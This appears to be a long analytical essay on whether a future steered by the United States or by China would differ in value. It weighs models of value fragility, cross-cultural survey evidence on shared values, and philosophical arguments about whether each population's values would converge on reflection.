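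A reader of MacAskill and finm's summary, posting as OscarD, suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that gradually levels off. One more happy star system would then barely change the score of a vast future. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed such a view, and agreed that it avoids the sudden jump. But it would still have to count only humanity's contribution, and it would probably make near-term extinction look very good.

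These objections concern which moral view is most defensible, so they do not show that ordinary people hold fussy views. MacAskill and finm concede a strong intuition that a guaranteed future of happy, free people is better than a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. Anyone who keeps that preference scores the happy future above 0.1, and perhaps far above it.

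In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes several easygoing positions that he thinks are "not totally doomed". In one, a person cares little about scale and wants only to have their own part of the universe as they like it and nothing morally repugnant in the rest. An American with these values might be quite content with a future steered by China if it left room for communities like theirs and avoided atrocities.

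Even if an evaluator's values are fussy, some futures may fall between superb and nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue against the view that every future lies near one of these extremes. They find that neither an upper limit on value nor the great superiority of the best uses of resources is an adequate reason to hold it. A US-steered and a China-steered future could therefore both have middling scores and still differ meaningfully.

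### Two populations that differ slightly on every factor

The product model gives a rough idea of how a small but consistent difference between populations would affect an evaluator who multiplies. Suppose that one population does 5 percent worse than the other on every factor. Its future is then worth 0.95ᴺ times as much as the other's, which is 77 percent with 5 factors, 36 percent with 20 and only 0.6 percent with 100. (The 5 percent is invented.)

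The absolute gap, *D*, behaves differently. If the better population scores 0.95 on every factor, the other scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and

*D* = 0.95ᴺ − 0.9025ᴺ.

| Number of factors | Better future | Worse future | Worse as a share of better | *D* | Better future's shortfall from a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 77% | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 49% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
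| 20 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 36% | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.00004 | 0.6% | 0.006 | 0.994 |

As the number of factors grows, *D* rises to a peak of about 0.25 at 13 or 14 factors and then falls, because the value of both futures approaches zero. With 100 factors, the better population's own mistakes would lose about 170 times as much value as the difference between the populations. Greater fragility can therefore make the choice of population less important, while making it more important that whoever shapes the future gets their values right.

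In MacAskill's example, the chance of survival is 80 percent and the surviving future is worth 0.1, on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. Removing all risk of extinction would add 0.02 to the expected value of the future, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much.

#### What the calculation depends on

The pattern changes if the evaluator's own values steer the future. If the US population achieved everything it aimed for, a US-steered future would score 1 on every factor for an American whose values exactly matched the national average. For this person, *D* would be 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which keeps growing with the number of factors and reaches 0.994 at 100. But few people match their country's average on everything. The table describes someone who loses 5 percent on each factor to their compatriots' values, and another 5 percent to the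 other country's.

The calculation also assumes that one population does worse on every factor. If each population did better on half of them, by the same proportion, the two futures would be equally good however many factors there were. If chance decided which population did better on each factor, the differences would partly cancel, and with 100 factors the worse future would typically be worth about 60 percent as much as the better one, instead of 0.6 percent. Many gaps in a survey would therefore be weak evidence about *D* unless most of them favored the same population by the evaluator's standards.

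A single large flaw causes the same proportional loss however many factors there are. Suppose two populations score 0.95 on every factor, except that one scores only 0.03 on its treatment of digital minds. The future of the population with the flaw is worth about 3 percent as much as the other's, whether there are 5 factors or 100.

With 100 factors, the value of *D* is also small only relative to a perfect score, which may not be feasible. OscarD asked whether an extreme view might find most of the possible value beyond the 99.99th percentile, which the value scale sets to 1. It would with 100 random factors, because the product at that percentile is only about 10⁻²⁹. Both futures in the table's last row would therefore score far above 1 on that scale. A future that scores near zero may also still be good. Moorhouse points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one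 could be wildly better than the world today.

#### Where the choice of population matters most

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on MacAskill and finm's summary, argues that anyone trying to improve the future should focus on cases where value is less fragile. If a good future requires getting very many things right, people will still get many of them wrong after any one improvement. Raising the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the maximum multiplies it by ten but gains almost nothing compared with reaching the maximum.

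The same reasoning applies to the choice between populations. If an evaluator thinks that 5, 20 and 100 factors are equally likely, the expected value of *D* is about 0.14, and the 100-factor case contributes only about 1 percent of that. Someone who believes that value is extremely fragile therefore has less reason to care which population steers the future, unless one of them would come close to perfection.

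MacAskill replied that Shulman's point holds for 100 factors but perhaps not for 5, and that the best opportunities may be in cases with only a few factors. He also mentioned changes that improve all the factors together. Choosing between two populations could be such a change if one reasoned better in general, but none of the surveys discussed so far measured general reasoning ability.

### When the evaluator is unsure which view is right

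MacAskill accepted Shulman's argument when the reason for optimism is that future people will discover what is best and pursue it. He rejected it when the reason is that an easygoing moral view might be correct, because the argument then compares scores from different moral views as if they used the same units.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difficulty with an evaluator who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views, one unbounded and two bounded. The views' scores for the solar-system-sized future described earlier are 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, which average about 0.53. That average depends on the convention of setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this convention, the discovery would have cut the unbounded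 view's influence on a decision about a single galaxy, for example, to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider absurd.

The convention could determine which population an evaluator prefers. Suppose someone is equally confident in a linear view, on which *D* is 0.0001, and an easygoing view, on which *D* is −0.1. The average is about −0.05, which favors the China-steered future. But if the distance from extinction to the best feasible future matters 10,000 times as much on the linear view, the average becomes 0.45 in the easygoing view's units, which favors the US-steered future.

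Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible methods of comparison give unbounded views more weight than the simple average does, at least when every option is better than extinction. They also mention the counterargument that, before knowing what the universe was like, a supporter of an unbounded view would want the most influence in universes where people could create far more value than in this one. In return, that supporter should accept very little influence here.

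Bad futures can matter even more. On one of the three views, value has an upper limit but no lower limit, and the worst feasible future scores −10,000. For an evaluator who held this view, an extra one-in-10,000 chance of that future would be as bad as losing the entire value of the best feasible one. If they thought one population's attitude to punishment added that much risk, the added risk could outweigh all that population's advantages on other questions.

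## The reply that shared values decide most of the outcome

Americans and Chinese people have a great deal in common. Nearly everyone in both countries wants their children to be healthy, enjoys the company of friends and hates being in pain. If shared values like these account for most of what makes life good, either population would create a future that the other finds mostly good, and the differences that surveys measure would affect only the rest of its value. For example, an American might miss some personal freedom in a future steered by China but still think that billions of long and happy lives matter far more.

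### Evidence that populations share values

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) asked whether people in different countries put values in the same order of importance. Respondents rated 56 or 57 values, such as freedom and social order, as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The researchers sorted 45 of these values into ten types. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, then repeated the analysis with about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and about 19,000 students in 54.

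All three sets of samples produced nearly the same order. Benevolence came first, followed by self-direction and universalism, and power came last. The table gives the students' average ratings, adjusted for differences in how people in each country use the scale.

| Type of value | Students worldwide | American students |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) | 4.59 | 4.70 |
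| Self-direction (independent thought and action) | 4.58 | 4.37 |
| Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | 4.25 | 3.77 |
| Achievement (success by society's standards) | 4.02 | 4.54 |
| Security (safety and stability) | 3.99 | 3.86 |
| Conformity (restraint, obedience, politeness) | 3.98 | 4.18 |
| Hedonism (pleasure) | 3.82 | 4.52 |
| Stimulation (excitement and novelty) | 3.43 | 3.53 |
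| Tradition (respect for custom and religion) | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| Power (status and control over others) | 2.39 | 2.67 |

Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each country's ratings with the average of the other countries. In 83 percent of samples the correlation was at least 0.80. The correlation was 0.95 for American teachers and 0.89 for American students. The Chinese correlations were somewhat lower, at 0.75 for teachers, 0.81 for students and 0.83 for 208 factory workers in Shanghai. The clearest exceptions were the Black African samples and the students in Fiji and the Philippines, who rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low.

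Two countries can both resemble the world average without closely resembling each other. If their correlations with the average are *a* and *b*, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)].

For American and Chinese students, that range runs from about 0.45 to 0.99. The data are also old, since researchers collected the Chinese and American answers between 1988 and 1996.

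Two populations' values can also correlate highly and still differ on the value that matters most. American students resemble students elsewhere overall, but their rating for universalism is half a point below the world average, or 1.7 times the standard deviation of national averages. If concern for strangers decides how a population treats unfamiliar kinds of minds, this one difference could matter more than agreement on the other nine value types.

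#### Overlap between countries

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, think psychologists pay too much attention to differences. They analyzed answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries on 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten types of value, trust in other people and attitudes to stealing and domestic violence. On average, two countries' answers overlapped by 84 percent. The average overlap was higher between income groups, at 96 percent, and between men and women, at 97 percent.

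An overlap of 84 percent is the same as a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is an ordinary size. Expressing the gap as an overlap makes it sound more reassuring, but does not show that survey gaps are smaller than they seemed.

The researchers' other measure, the difference between two countries' median answers divided by the length of the scale, averaged only 14 percent. People in all 60 countries tended to trust science, for instance, though much more in some countries than in others. But a few differences were very large. On sexual and personal matters such as homosexuality and abortion, the smallest overlap between two countries was 6 percent. Pakistani respondents found such behavior the least justifiable, and Dutch and Swedish respondents the most.

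Groups with broadly similar values can also make opposite decisions. *Leavers and Remainers after the Brexit referendum* reports an average overlap of 90 percent between 1,506 supporters and opponents of Britain's departure from the European Union.

#### Cooperative morals in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for shared morals in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. In 3,460 paragraphs, they found 962 moral judgments of these behaviors, 961 of them favorable. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who admired open theft as a show of dominance, though seven other passages showed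 that they also valued respect for property.

A ProSocial World (2018) essay on the study concludes that there is "a common core of universal moral principles". The evidence is strong that no society in the sample clearly condemned any of the seven behaviors, but weaker on how widely people hold these principles. The researchers found approval of respect for property in 54 societies but of fair division in only nine, perhaps because anthropologists had not written about fair division. The sample included the Hokkien of Taiwan, for whom the researchers found approval of all seven behaviors, but neither mainland China nor the general population of the United States.

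In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that morality covers much more than cooperation, including sex and the treatment of the dead. Hanel and colleagues found the least overlap between countries on sexual conduct, so a list of morals that leaves it out will make societies look more alike than they are.

The study also could not measure how strongly people held these morals or what they did when two of the morals conflicted. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the wider group in some societies and after it in others. Two populations could therefore approve of the same things and still make different choices when those things conflicted.

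The evidence could support three conclusions: shared goods supply most of a future's value, shared goods take so few resources that any rich civilization would provide them, or shared values only prevent the worst futures.

### If shared goods supply most of the value

Suppose that shared goods supply 90 percent of a future's value for an American evaluator, and that a China-steered future provides all of them. On the contested remainder, it does only 20 percent as well as the evaluator would like. If the evaluator adds the two parts, the future scores

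0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

If the contested part instead multiplies the whole, the future scores 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. For an evaluator who would give a US-steered future a score of 1, *D* is 0.08 if the contested part is added and 0.8 if it multiplies. To have the United States steer, that evaluator should accept an extinction risk of up to 8 percent in the first case and up to 80 percent in the second.

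An evaluator could also take a position in between, such as multiplying the two parts but giving the contested one less influence by raising each part's score to the power of its weight. The future then scores 1^0.9 × 0.2^0.1, or about 0.85. The table compares the three methods, assuming that shared goods are always present in full.

| How well the future does on the contested part | Adding | Multiplying with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Contested part multiplies the whole |
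|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The claim that shared goods supply "most of the value" makes sense only if the evaluator adds their value to that of the contested goods. If the evaluator multiplies the two instead, losing either one reduces the total to zero, so neither supplies 90 percent of it.

The right method depends on what the disagreement is about. If two populations disagree about whether a mind has to be conscious for its life to have value, multiplying is appropriate, because a world of unconscious minds is worthless to anyone who thinks consciousness is required. If they disagree about how much tradition a good life needs, adding seems better, because few people who care little about tradition think their more traditional neighbors' lives are worthless. Most of the differences in the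 surveys above are of this milder kind, which favors the reply.

Even if we add up the value of each part of the future, the loss is at most 10 percent only if the contested tenth cannot have negative value. If a population used that tenth for something 20 times as bad as the best use is good, the total would be 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, which is worse than extinction.

#### Where the 90 percent could come from

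No survey has measured the share of value that two populations have in common. An overlap of 84 percent means that people in two countries often give similar answers, not that they would get 84 percent of what they want from each other's futures.

The importance ratings in the table of students' values allow a rough calculation if we treat each rating as the value of one unit of that good and assume that people add the goods together. American students' ratings range from 0.89 times the world average, for universalism, to 1.18 times, for hedonism. By the same reasoning as in the earlier example of freedom and order, if students with average ratings steered the future, an evaluator with the American ratings would keep at least 0.89/1.18, or about 75 percent, of the best feasible value. This minimum holds no matter how the goods compete for resources.

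The figure is only an illustration, because someone who rates pleasure at 4 and power at 2 may not think a unit of pleasure is worth exactly two units of power, and because the comparison is with the average country, not with China. The figure still shows that if people value a future by adding up the goods in it, differences in emphasis this small cannot ruin it.

### If abundance makes shared goods cheap

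A population that cared only moderately about health, safety or time with family might still provide plenty of all three if doing so took almost no resources. An advanced civilization could cure diseases and end poverty with a tiny part of its resources, and few people in either country would object. Both populations could then provide the shared goods even if they gave them different priorities, because neither would have to choose between these goods and its other aims.

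This argument works well for evaluators whose wants are limited. Suppose that an American gets 90 percent of the possible value from a world where everyone is healthy, safe and free from poverty, and that achieving this takes one-thousandth of the available resources. A China-steered future that achieved it and spent the rest on projects the American found pointless but harmless would still score 0.9.

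But the same abundance makes contested goods more important to evaluators whose wants grow with the resources available. A civilization with twice what it needs to satisfy everyone's shared wants uses half its resources on them, while one with a million times what it needs uses a millionth. Almost everything then goes to whatever the population wants next, and the two countries may disagree about what that is. Someone with a linear view will judge the future almost entirely by how those remaining resources are used.

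Some things that people across societies want also stay scarce however rich a civilization becomes. For example, only one nation can be the most powerful, even if every nation is prosperous. Schwartz and Bardi's results are fairly encouraging here, since people in most countries rate power as the least important type of value. The wish to put one's own nation first is more of a problem, because Curry and colleagues counted favoring one's own group, and even going to war to defend it, as examples of a moral value that societies share.

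Abundance also cannot satisfy someone who objects to what other people do with their share. An American who hates torture wherever it happens gains little from living comfortably in a galaxy where it continues.

### If shared values only prevent the worst futures

A more modest conclusion is that shared values limit how bad the future would be. Almost nobody wants to exterminate humanity or fill the universe with misery, so a future steered by either population would probably avoid both. Carlsmith's view that many people would do far better than a paperclip-maximizing AI is one such claim. This conclusion is easier to defend than the other two because it requires agreement only about what is terrible.

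How much this guarantees depends on what the evaluator cares about most. If they mainly want to avoid futures worse than extinction, two populations that both avoid them are about equally good, and *D* is small. For someone who hopes for the best feasible future, knowing that both populations score at least 0 leaves *D* almost entirely undetermined.

Majority opinion somewhat supports the idea of a minimum. In the data that Hanel and colleagues analyzed, Rwandans were the most accepting of violence such as a man beating his wife, but even the average Rwandan rated it closer to unjustifiable than to justifiable. A majority vote would probably reject such violence everywhere, but a minority that controlled its own part of the future could still practice it.

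Punishment is the most obvious gap in the minimum. People who hate suffering may still want it for people they think deserve it, as the survey on eternal punishment suggests. The cooperative morals do not close this gap, because Curry and colleagues counted revenge as a form of reciprocity, one of the seven behaviors that societies approve of. A dislike of pain and a belief in just punishment can both be widespread, and a population has to decide which takes priority.

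### Agreement about words

One objection to all three versions is that people may agree on a value but disagree about what it requires. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on the study of 60 societies, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who had worked more thought a division in proportion to work was fairer, while the other preferred equal shares. Both valued fairness, but each favored the division that gave them more.

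The same thing happens within a single moral tradition. In another comment, the philosopher David Wong contrasts Confucius with the later Confucian philosopher Xunzi, both of whom valued family and justice. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

Schwartz and Bardi guarded against this problem by leaving out 11 values because statistical analysis suggested that their meanings varied between cultures. This makes the comparison of the remaining 45 more trustworthy, but it also means the study measures agreement only on values that people understand in similar ways. The 11 omitted values include true friendship, mature love and meaning in life, which many people would put near the center of a good future. Even among the 45, "national security" presumably means the security of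 China to a Chinese respondent and of the United States to an American.

Defenders of the reply can answer that much of the evidence concerns specific acts. Hanel and colleagues asked about stealing and about men beating their wives, not just about honesty or kindness. Disagreements about how to apply a value also often make little difference to how good the outcome is. A rich society could give everyone enough to live well whether it divided wealth equally or according to work, so a person with limited wants would lose little under the rule they didn't favor. The answer is less convincing when a word covers things that differ completely in value. If one population counts a convincing simulation of friendship as friendship and the other does not, sharing the word does not ensure that a future one considers good would also be good by the other's standards.

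### Questions that shared values do not answer

The other objection is that shared values may not settle the questions that matter most. Digital minds and the ideal size of a population are not covered by any of Schwartz and Bardi's 45 values, the 22 variables in the study of overlap or the seven cooperative behaviors. Two societies could agree completely on how to treat family, neighbors and property, yet have no view on whether to create a trillion digital people.

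Some shared values might extend to new cases such as digital minds. Someone who cares about suffering because of how it feels has a reason to care about any being that can suffer, whatever it is made of. But Curry and colleagues found that people approve of helping their own family and group, and someone who thinks of morality mainly in those terms may see no reason to include digital minds.

Two populations that are both undecided on a question do not yet differ on it. If both go on to neglect digital minds, an evaluator who cares about those minds will think both futures poor, but *D* may still be small. *D* could be very large if the populations settle the question differently. Suppose each is equally likely to protect or neglect digital minds, and they decide independently. They will then disagree half the time. But each is equally likely to be the one that protects digital minds, so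 this possibility gives the evaluator no reason in advance to prefer either population.

Evidence that one population was more likely to protect digital minds would change this. Universalism is the closest of the ten value types to that attitude, though it covers only people and nature. American students gave it a low rating, which is a slight reason to worry about a US-steered future but not a reason to prefer a China-steered one, because Schwartz and Bardi give no separate universalism score for China.

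## Whether each population's values would converge on reflection

Most people in the United States and China have probably never considered how to treat digital minds or how many people the future should contain. They do have opinions about punishment, but few have tested those opinions against the best arguments on the other side. If both populations thought about such questions for centuries before deciding anything permanent, today's survey answers might be a poor guide to the futures they would choose. Reflection could remove the survey gap, leave it alone or widen it. (How much harm a remaining gap would do is a separate question, which depends on value fragility.)

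### What it means to extrapolate values

Extrapolating someone's values means working out what those values would be without factual mistakes. For example, a patient who refuses a vaccine because of a false rumor does, in one sense, want it. Philosophers disagree about what else extrapolation should correct.

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines each one vividly, favors nobody and has consistent attitudes, but is otherwise a normal human being. In 1979 Richard Brandt applied a similar test to a person's own desires. He called a desire rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind.

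In 1986, Peter Railton held that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want the actual person to want. For example, someone who knew everything about chess would not want lessons, but might advise their less knowledgeable self to take some. Michael Smith extended this approach to morality in 1994, holding that the right act is the one that all fully rational people would want done in the circumstances. Smith's theory depends on convergence, because if fully rational people would want different things, no single fact about their wishes could make an act right.

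Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004, applies the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky saw three possible problems with the extrapolation: its result might be hard to predict (he called this spread), people's wishes might contradict each other (muddle), or the result might be very hard to explain to the people it came from (distance). He thought the AI should require more agreement the more narrowly it would steer the future.

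### Choices in extrapolating a population

A population has no single mind to inform and correct, so a procedure could either extrapolate each citizen's values separately and then combine the results, or work out what the citizens would value if they deliberated together. This choice can matter more than the difference in values that the survey measured.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill's sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after ten meters, but if they walk 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

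Suppose reflection typically moves each citizen's view by three standard deviations, in a direction unrelated to anyone else's. In a population of 300 million, these movements almost completely cancel, and the average shifts by about 3/√300,000,000, or 0.0002 standard deviations. If the citizens instead deliberate as one group and all move together, the average shifts by the full three standard deviations. Two countries that did this separately would typically end up 3 × √2, or about 4.2, standard deviations apart, even if they started with no gap. Deliberation within each country could therefore bring its citizens into agreement while widening the gap between the countries. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this problem by treating humanity as one group.

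The procedure must also specify what people learn and in what order. Someone who first hears at length from victims of violent crime might come to see retribution as a basic requirement of justice, and later hear about offenders' childhoods without changing their mind. Someone who hears the same material in the opposite order might never form that commitment, even though both people end up with all the facts.

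The order in which a group votes on its options can change the outcome even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a population is choosing between staying in the solar system, filling the galaxy with biological people and filling it with digital minds. A third of citizens rank the options in that order. Another third prefer biological people, then digital minds, then staying. The rest prefer digital minds, then staying, then biological people. Two-thirds of citizens then prefer staying to biological people, two-thirds prefer biological people to digital minds, and two-thirds prefer digital minds to staying. If the population votes between two options and then between the winner and the third, any of the three can win, depending on which pair comes first.

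Citizens could reflect on which procedure to use for examining their values, but they would need a procedure for that reflection too. They also can't rely on the approval of people who have already completed a procedure, since converts to a sect usually approve of how they came to join.

Even the values people start from may be unstable. Sixth Tone's *The other side of the tracks* reports that in a Chinese study of moral dilemmas, young people with traditional views gave more weight to relationships. The researchers, Peng and Liu, then set out to test whether showing students symbols of traditional or modern culture would change their answers. If it did, an extrapolation from those answers would depend partly on what the students had just seen.

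### What can happen to the gap

A simple model separates the possible results. Let *x* be a citizen's present view, with an average of 0 in one country and *d* in the other and a standard deviation of 1 in both. After reflection, the citizen's view is

*y* = λ*x* + ε.

Here λ is the share of the original differences that remains, and ε is a personal drift, independent of nationality and starting view, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The gap between the two averages becomes λ*d*, and the spread within each country becomes √(λ² + σ²). The table starts from *d* = 0.5.

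| Result of reflection | λ | σ | Gap between averages, in original units | Spread within each country | Gap in new standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full convergence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Partial convergence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal spread | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drift from the starting view | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| Amplified differences | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

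Under full convergence, everyone ends up with the same view, while under partial convergence people's views move closer together but still differ. In this example, partial convergence halves both the gap between the countries and the spread within each of them, so a survey that reported the gap only in standard deviations would show no change. Under drift, the gap in such a survey appears to shrink by two-thirds, although the averages are as far apart as before.

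Under equal spread, each country would contain the same mixture of, for example, utilitarians, religious believers and egoists, so the national gap would disappear even though people would still disagree. If the two countries also made decisions in the same way, *D*, the difference in value between the US-steered and China-steered futures, would be zero for every evaluator. Many Americans might still dislike the US-steered future, but they would have no reason to expect the China-steered future to be better or worse.

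So even if people will disagree forever, Americans and Chinese will disagree as groups only if the values people end up with depend on which country they started in.

### Reasons to expect convergence

#### Correcting mistakes about facts

Many moral disagreements rest on disagreements about non-moral questions. Two people may differ over the death penalty only because one thinks it deters murder and the other doesn't. The philosopher Richard Boyd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, expected that agreement on non-moral questions would remove almost all the moral disagreement that arises in ordinary life.

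The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021, last revised March 2026) calls disagreements "radical" if they would persist in the best conditions people could hope for. It lists several ways to argue that a disagreement is not radical. The parties may be biased, unimaginative or protecting their own interests, or may not have thought about the matter systematically. Their disagreement may also be only apparent. If people in one society accept polygamy and people in another reject it, each group may be judging it only for their own conditions, and both may accept the same underlying principles.

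Suppose four-fifths of a gap of 0.5 comes from mistaken beliefs in one or both countries. Correcting those beliefs would reduce the gap to 0.1. But mistaken beliefs can also hide a difference. Two populations might support the same prison sentences because one cares about retribution and the other overestimates how well long sentences deter crime. Better information would then create a gap that earlier surveys had not found.

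Some philosophers argue that the parties to many disputes already share their moral values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame dissertation, contends that disagreement cannot be explained away like this. The evidence on shared values suggests that Americans and Chinese emphasize broadly similar values, so they would begin reflecting from similar positions, but it does not show what they would conclude.

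#### Moral truths that reflection could find

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If reflection tends to uncover these truths, two populations could reach the same values for the same reason that two teams of astronomers can arrive at the same distance to a star.

Forethought considers convergence more likely if moral realism is true, but far from certain. The correct moral view might seem strange to most people, and those who came to believe it might not act on it. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation not to do it. If they are right, people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid finding out what morality requires. Externalists think someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and not care. If they are right, both populations could accept the same moral theory and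 still each pursue their own country's interests.

Realism may also be true without producing agreement, because a moral truth could exist even if no population ever found it. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, denies that disagreement undermines his strong form of realism, and the philosopher Prabhpal Singh concludes that lasting disagreement among expert moral philosophers is not a problem for realism. Both defend realism without predicting that populations' values would converge.

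Forethought asks whether most people with power would converge on a correct view and be motivated to act on it. The comparison between countries requires less in one respect, because *D* can be zero even if the view is wrong. If Americans and Chinese reached the same terribly mistaken view on reflection and acted on it in the same way, it would not matter which of them shaped the long-run future.

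Philosophers also dispute whether people from different cultures mean the same thing by words such as "good". Dogramaci (2021) criticizes arguments by Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street that infer relativism from disagreement, using a theory of what words and thoughts refer to. The dispute affects how to describe a national difference in values more than how much the difference matters. If "good" meant one thing in English and another in Chinese, the two populations might not contradict each other, but they would still build different futures.

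#### Past convergence

Over the last few centuries, moral views in many countries have moved toward rejecting slavery and supporting greater equality for women. Forethought reports that, according to the World Values Survey, industrializing societies tend to move from traditional to secular values, and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. If better education and reasoning caused these changes, more of both might bring the values of Americans and Chinese even closer together.

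Forethought thinks the spread of liberal values is weak evidence that populations' values would converge on reflection. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them were powerful, and modern values might be less individualistic if China had been the first to industrialize. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit economies that depend on educated human workers, an advantage that would disappear once machines did the work. Trade and the fear of war also give countries a reason to conform. None of these causes has to continue into the far future.

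Progress on slavery and civil rights may be weak evidence about whether two populations would reach the same view of beings who can't argue for themselves. The groups that benefited from that progress could often protest and organize. Chickens can't, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Designers could also make digital minds that never complain.

Whether past change was for the better also depends on one's moral view. Under total utilitarianism, the shift to smaller families may have caused an enormous loss. Forethought estimates that more than a billion people would now live in the United States if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman.

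#### Wealth and patience

Great wealth could make people's actions more alike even if their values stayed the same. Most people care a lot about themselves and a little about others, and each additional dollar they spend on themselves usually does them less good than the last. Suppose someone gets ln(*c*) units of satisfaction from spending *c* units of money on themselves, and 0.001 units of satisfaction from each unit of money they spend on doing good. They do best by spending their first 1,000 units of money on themselves and the rest on doing good. If they had a million, they would spend 99.9 percent of it on doing good.

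The calculation shows that people will eventually spend almost all their money on their slowest-fading preference, but that preference need not be altruistic. Someone might want ever more blissful copies of themselves, or more galaxies than their rival. The amount that billionaires give away today is not encouraging. Forethought estimates their wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and their giving at about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. National pride could also be the slowest-fading preference in two populations, and wealth would then make their futures less alike.

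Patience could make the two countries' values converge without anyone changing their mind. People who care as much about the future as the present have a reason to save more, so their share of a country's wealth may grow. If their wealth grew by 3 percent a year and everyone else's by 2 percent, they would hold more than 99 percent of the country's wealth after 1,000 years, whether they started with 1 percent or 5 percent. So the same kind of people could come to dominate both countries. But patient people might want very different things from one another, and lock-in could happen long before they gained control.

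### Reasons to expect lasting differences

Part of today's moral agreement comes from social pressure. People who express very unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to cooperate with others, and over time this pressure can change what they sincerely believe. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which practiced polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890, its president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If a rich and secure society removed such pressures, opinions that people now suppress or never form might spread.

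Technology would also allow people to become less alike. Some might remain biological humans, while others might upload their minds to computers and redesign them. People might consult AI advisers with different training and personalities. Forethought expects that people who start out very similar could then diverge enormously. The two countries' values might differ after reflection if the countries relied on different advisers, even if their citizens began with identical values.

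#### Many consistent end points

Street has argued that perfectly consistent people could still value very different things. Philosophers illustrate this with an imaginary Caligula who wants to make others suffer, has all the facts and has no conflicting desires. Street thinks he need not be making a mistake by his own standards, because what someone has reason to do depends on the values they start from. Many feel that he must be making one. If Street is right, information and consistency alone cannot guarantee convergence.

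But an imaginary Caligula is weak evidence about real populations. Americans and Chinese people share an evolutionary history and most of their emotions, so the values they would reach on reflection might be much more alike than those of all possible minds. Defenders of convergence can drop the claim that every rational being would agree and predict only that humans would.

Forethought replies that shared human preferences leave too many questions unsettled. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about which pleasures are best, as in the hedonium example, and advanced minds could have a vast range of experiences that no human has had. Outside utilitarianism, people would have to agree on what makes a life go well, whether anything matters apart from how lives go, and how to weigh one good against another. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give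 simple principles that conflict with strong intuitions.

Suppose a future's value depends on 20 such choices, and two people have a 90 percent chance of reaching the same answer to each on reflection. If the choices are independent, the chance that they agree on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. This is a strong reason to doubt full convergence, but it applies to two Americans as much as to an American and a Chinese person. If nationality doesn't influence the answers, the spread is equal and *D* may be close to zero.

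The risk is greater when each population must choose a single answer by majority vote, because a tiny difference in values can produce opposite results if both votes are close. An evaluator who multiplies the factors might judge that a wrong answer to one such question removes much of the future's value, but would have no way to tell in advance which country would get it right.

#### People who do not follow their reflective selves

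The values people would reach on reflection affect the future only if people act on them. Forethought suspects that most people today would reject open-ended moral reflection as senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard their idealized selves as alien. Someone choosing a birthday present for their partner might suspect that after ages of reflection they would no longer put their partner's interests above a stranger's, but they would probably still buy the present.

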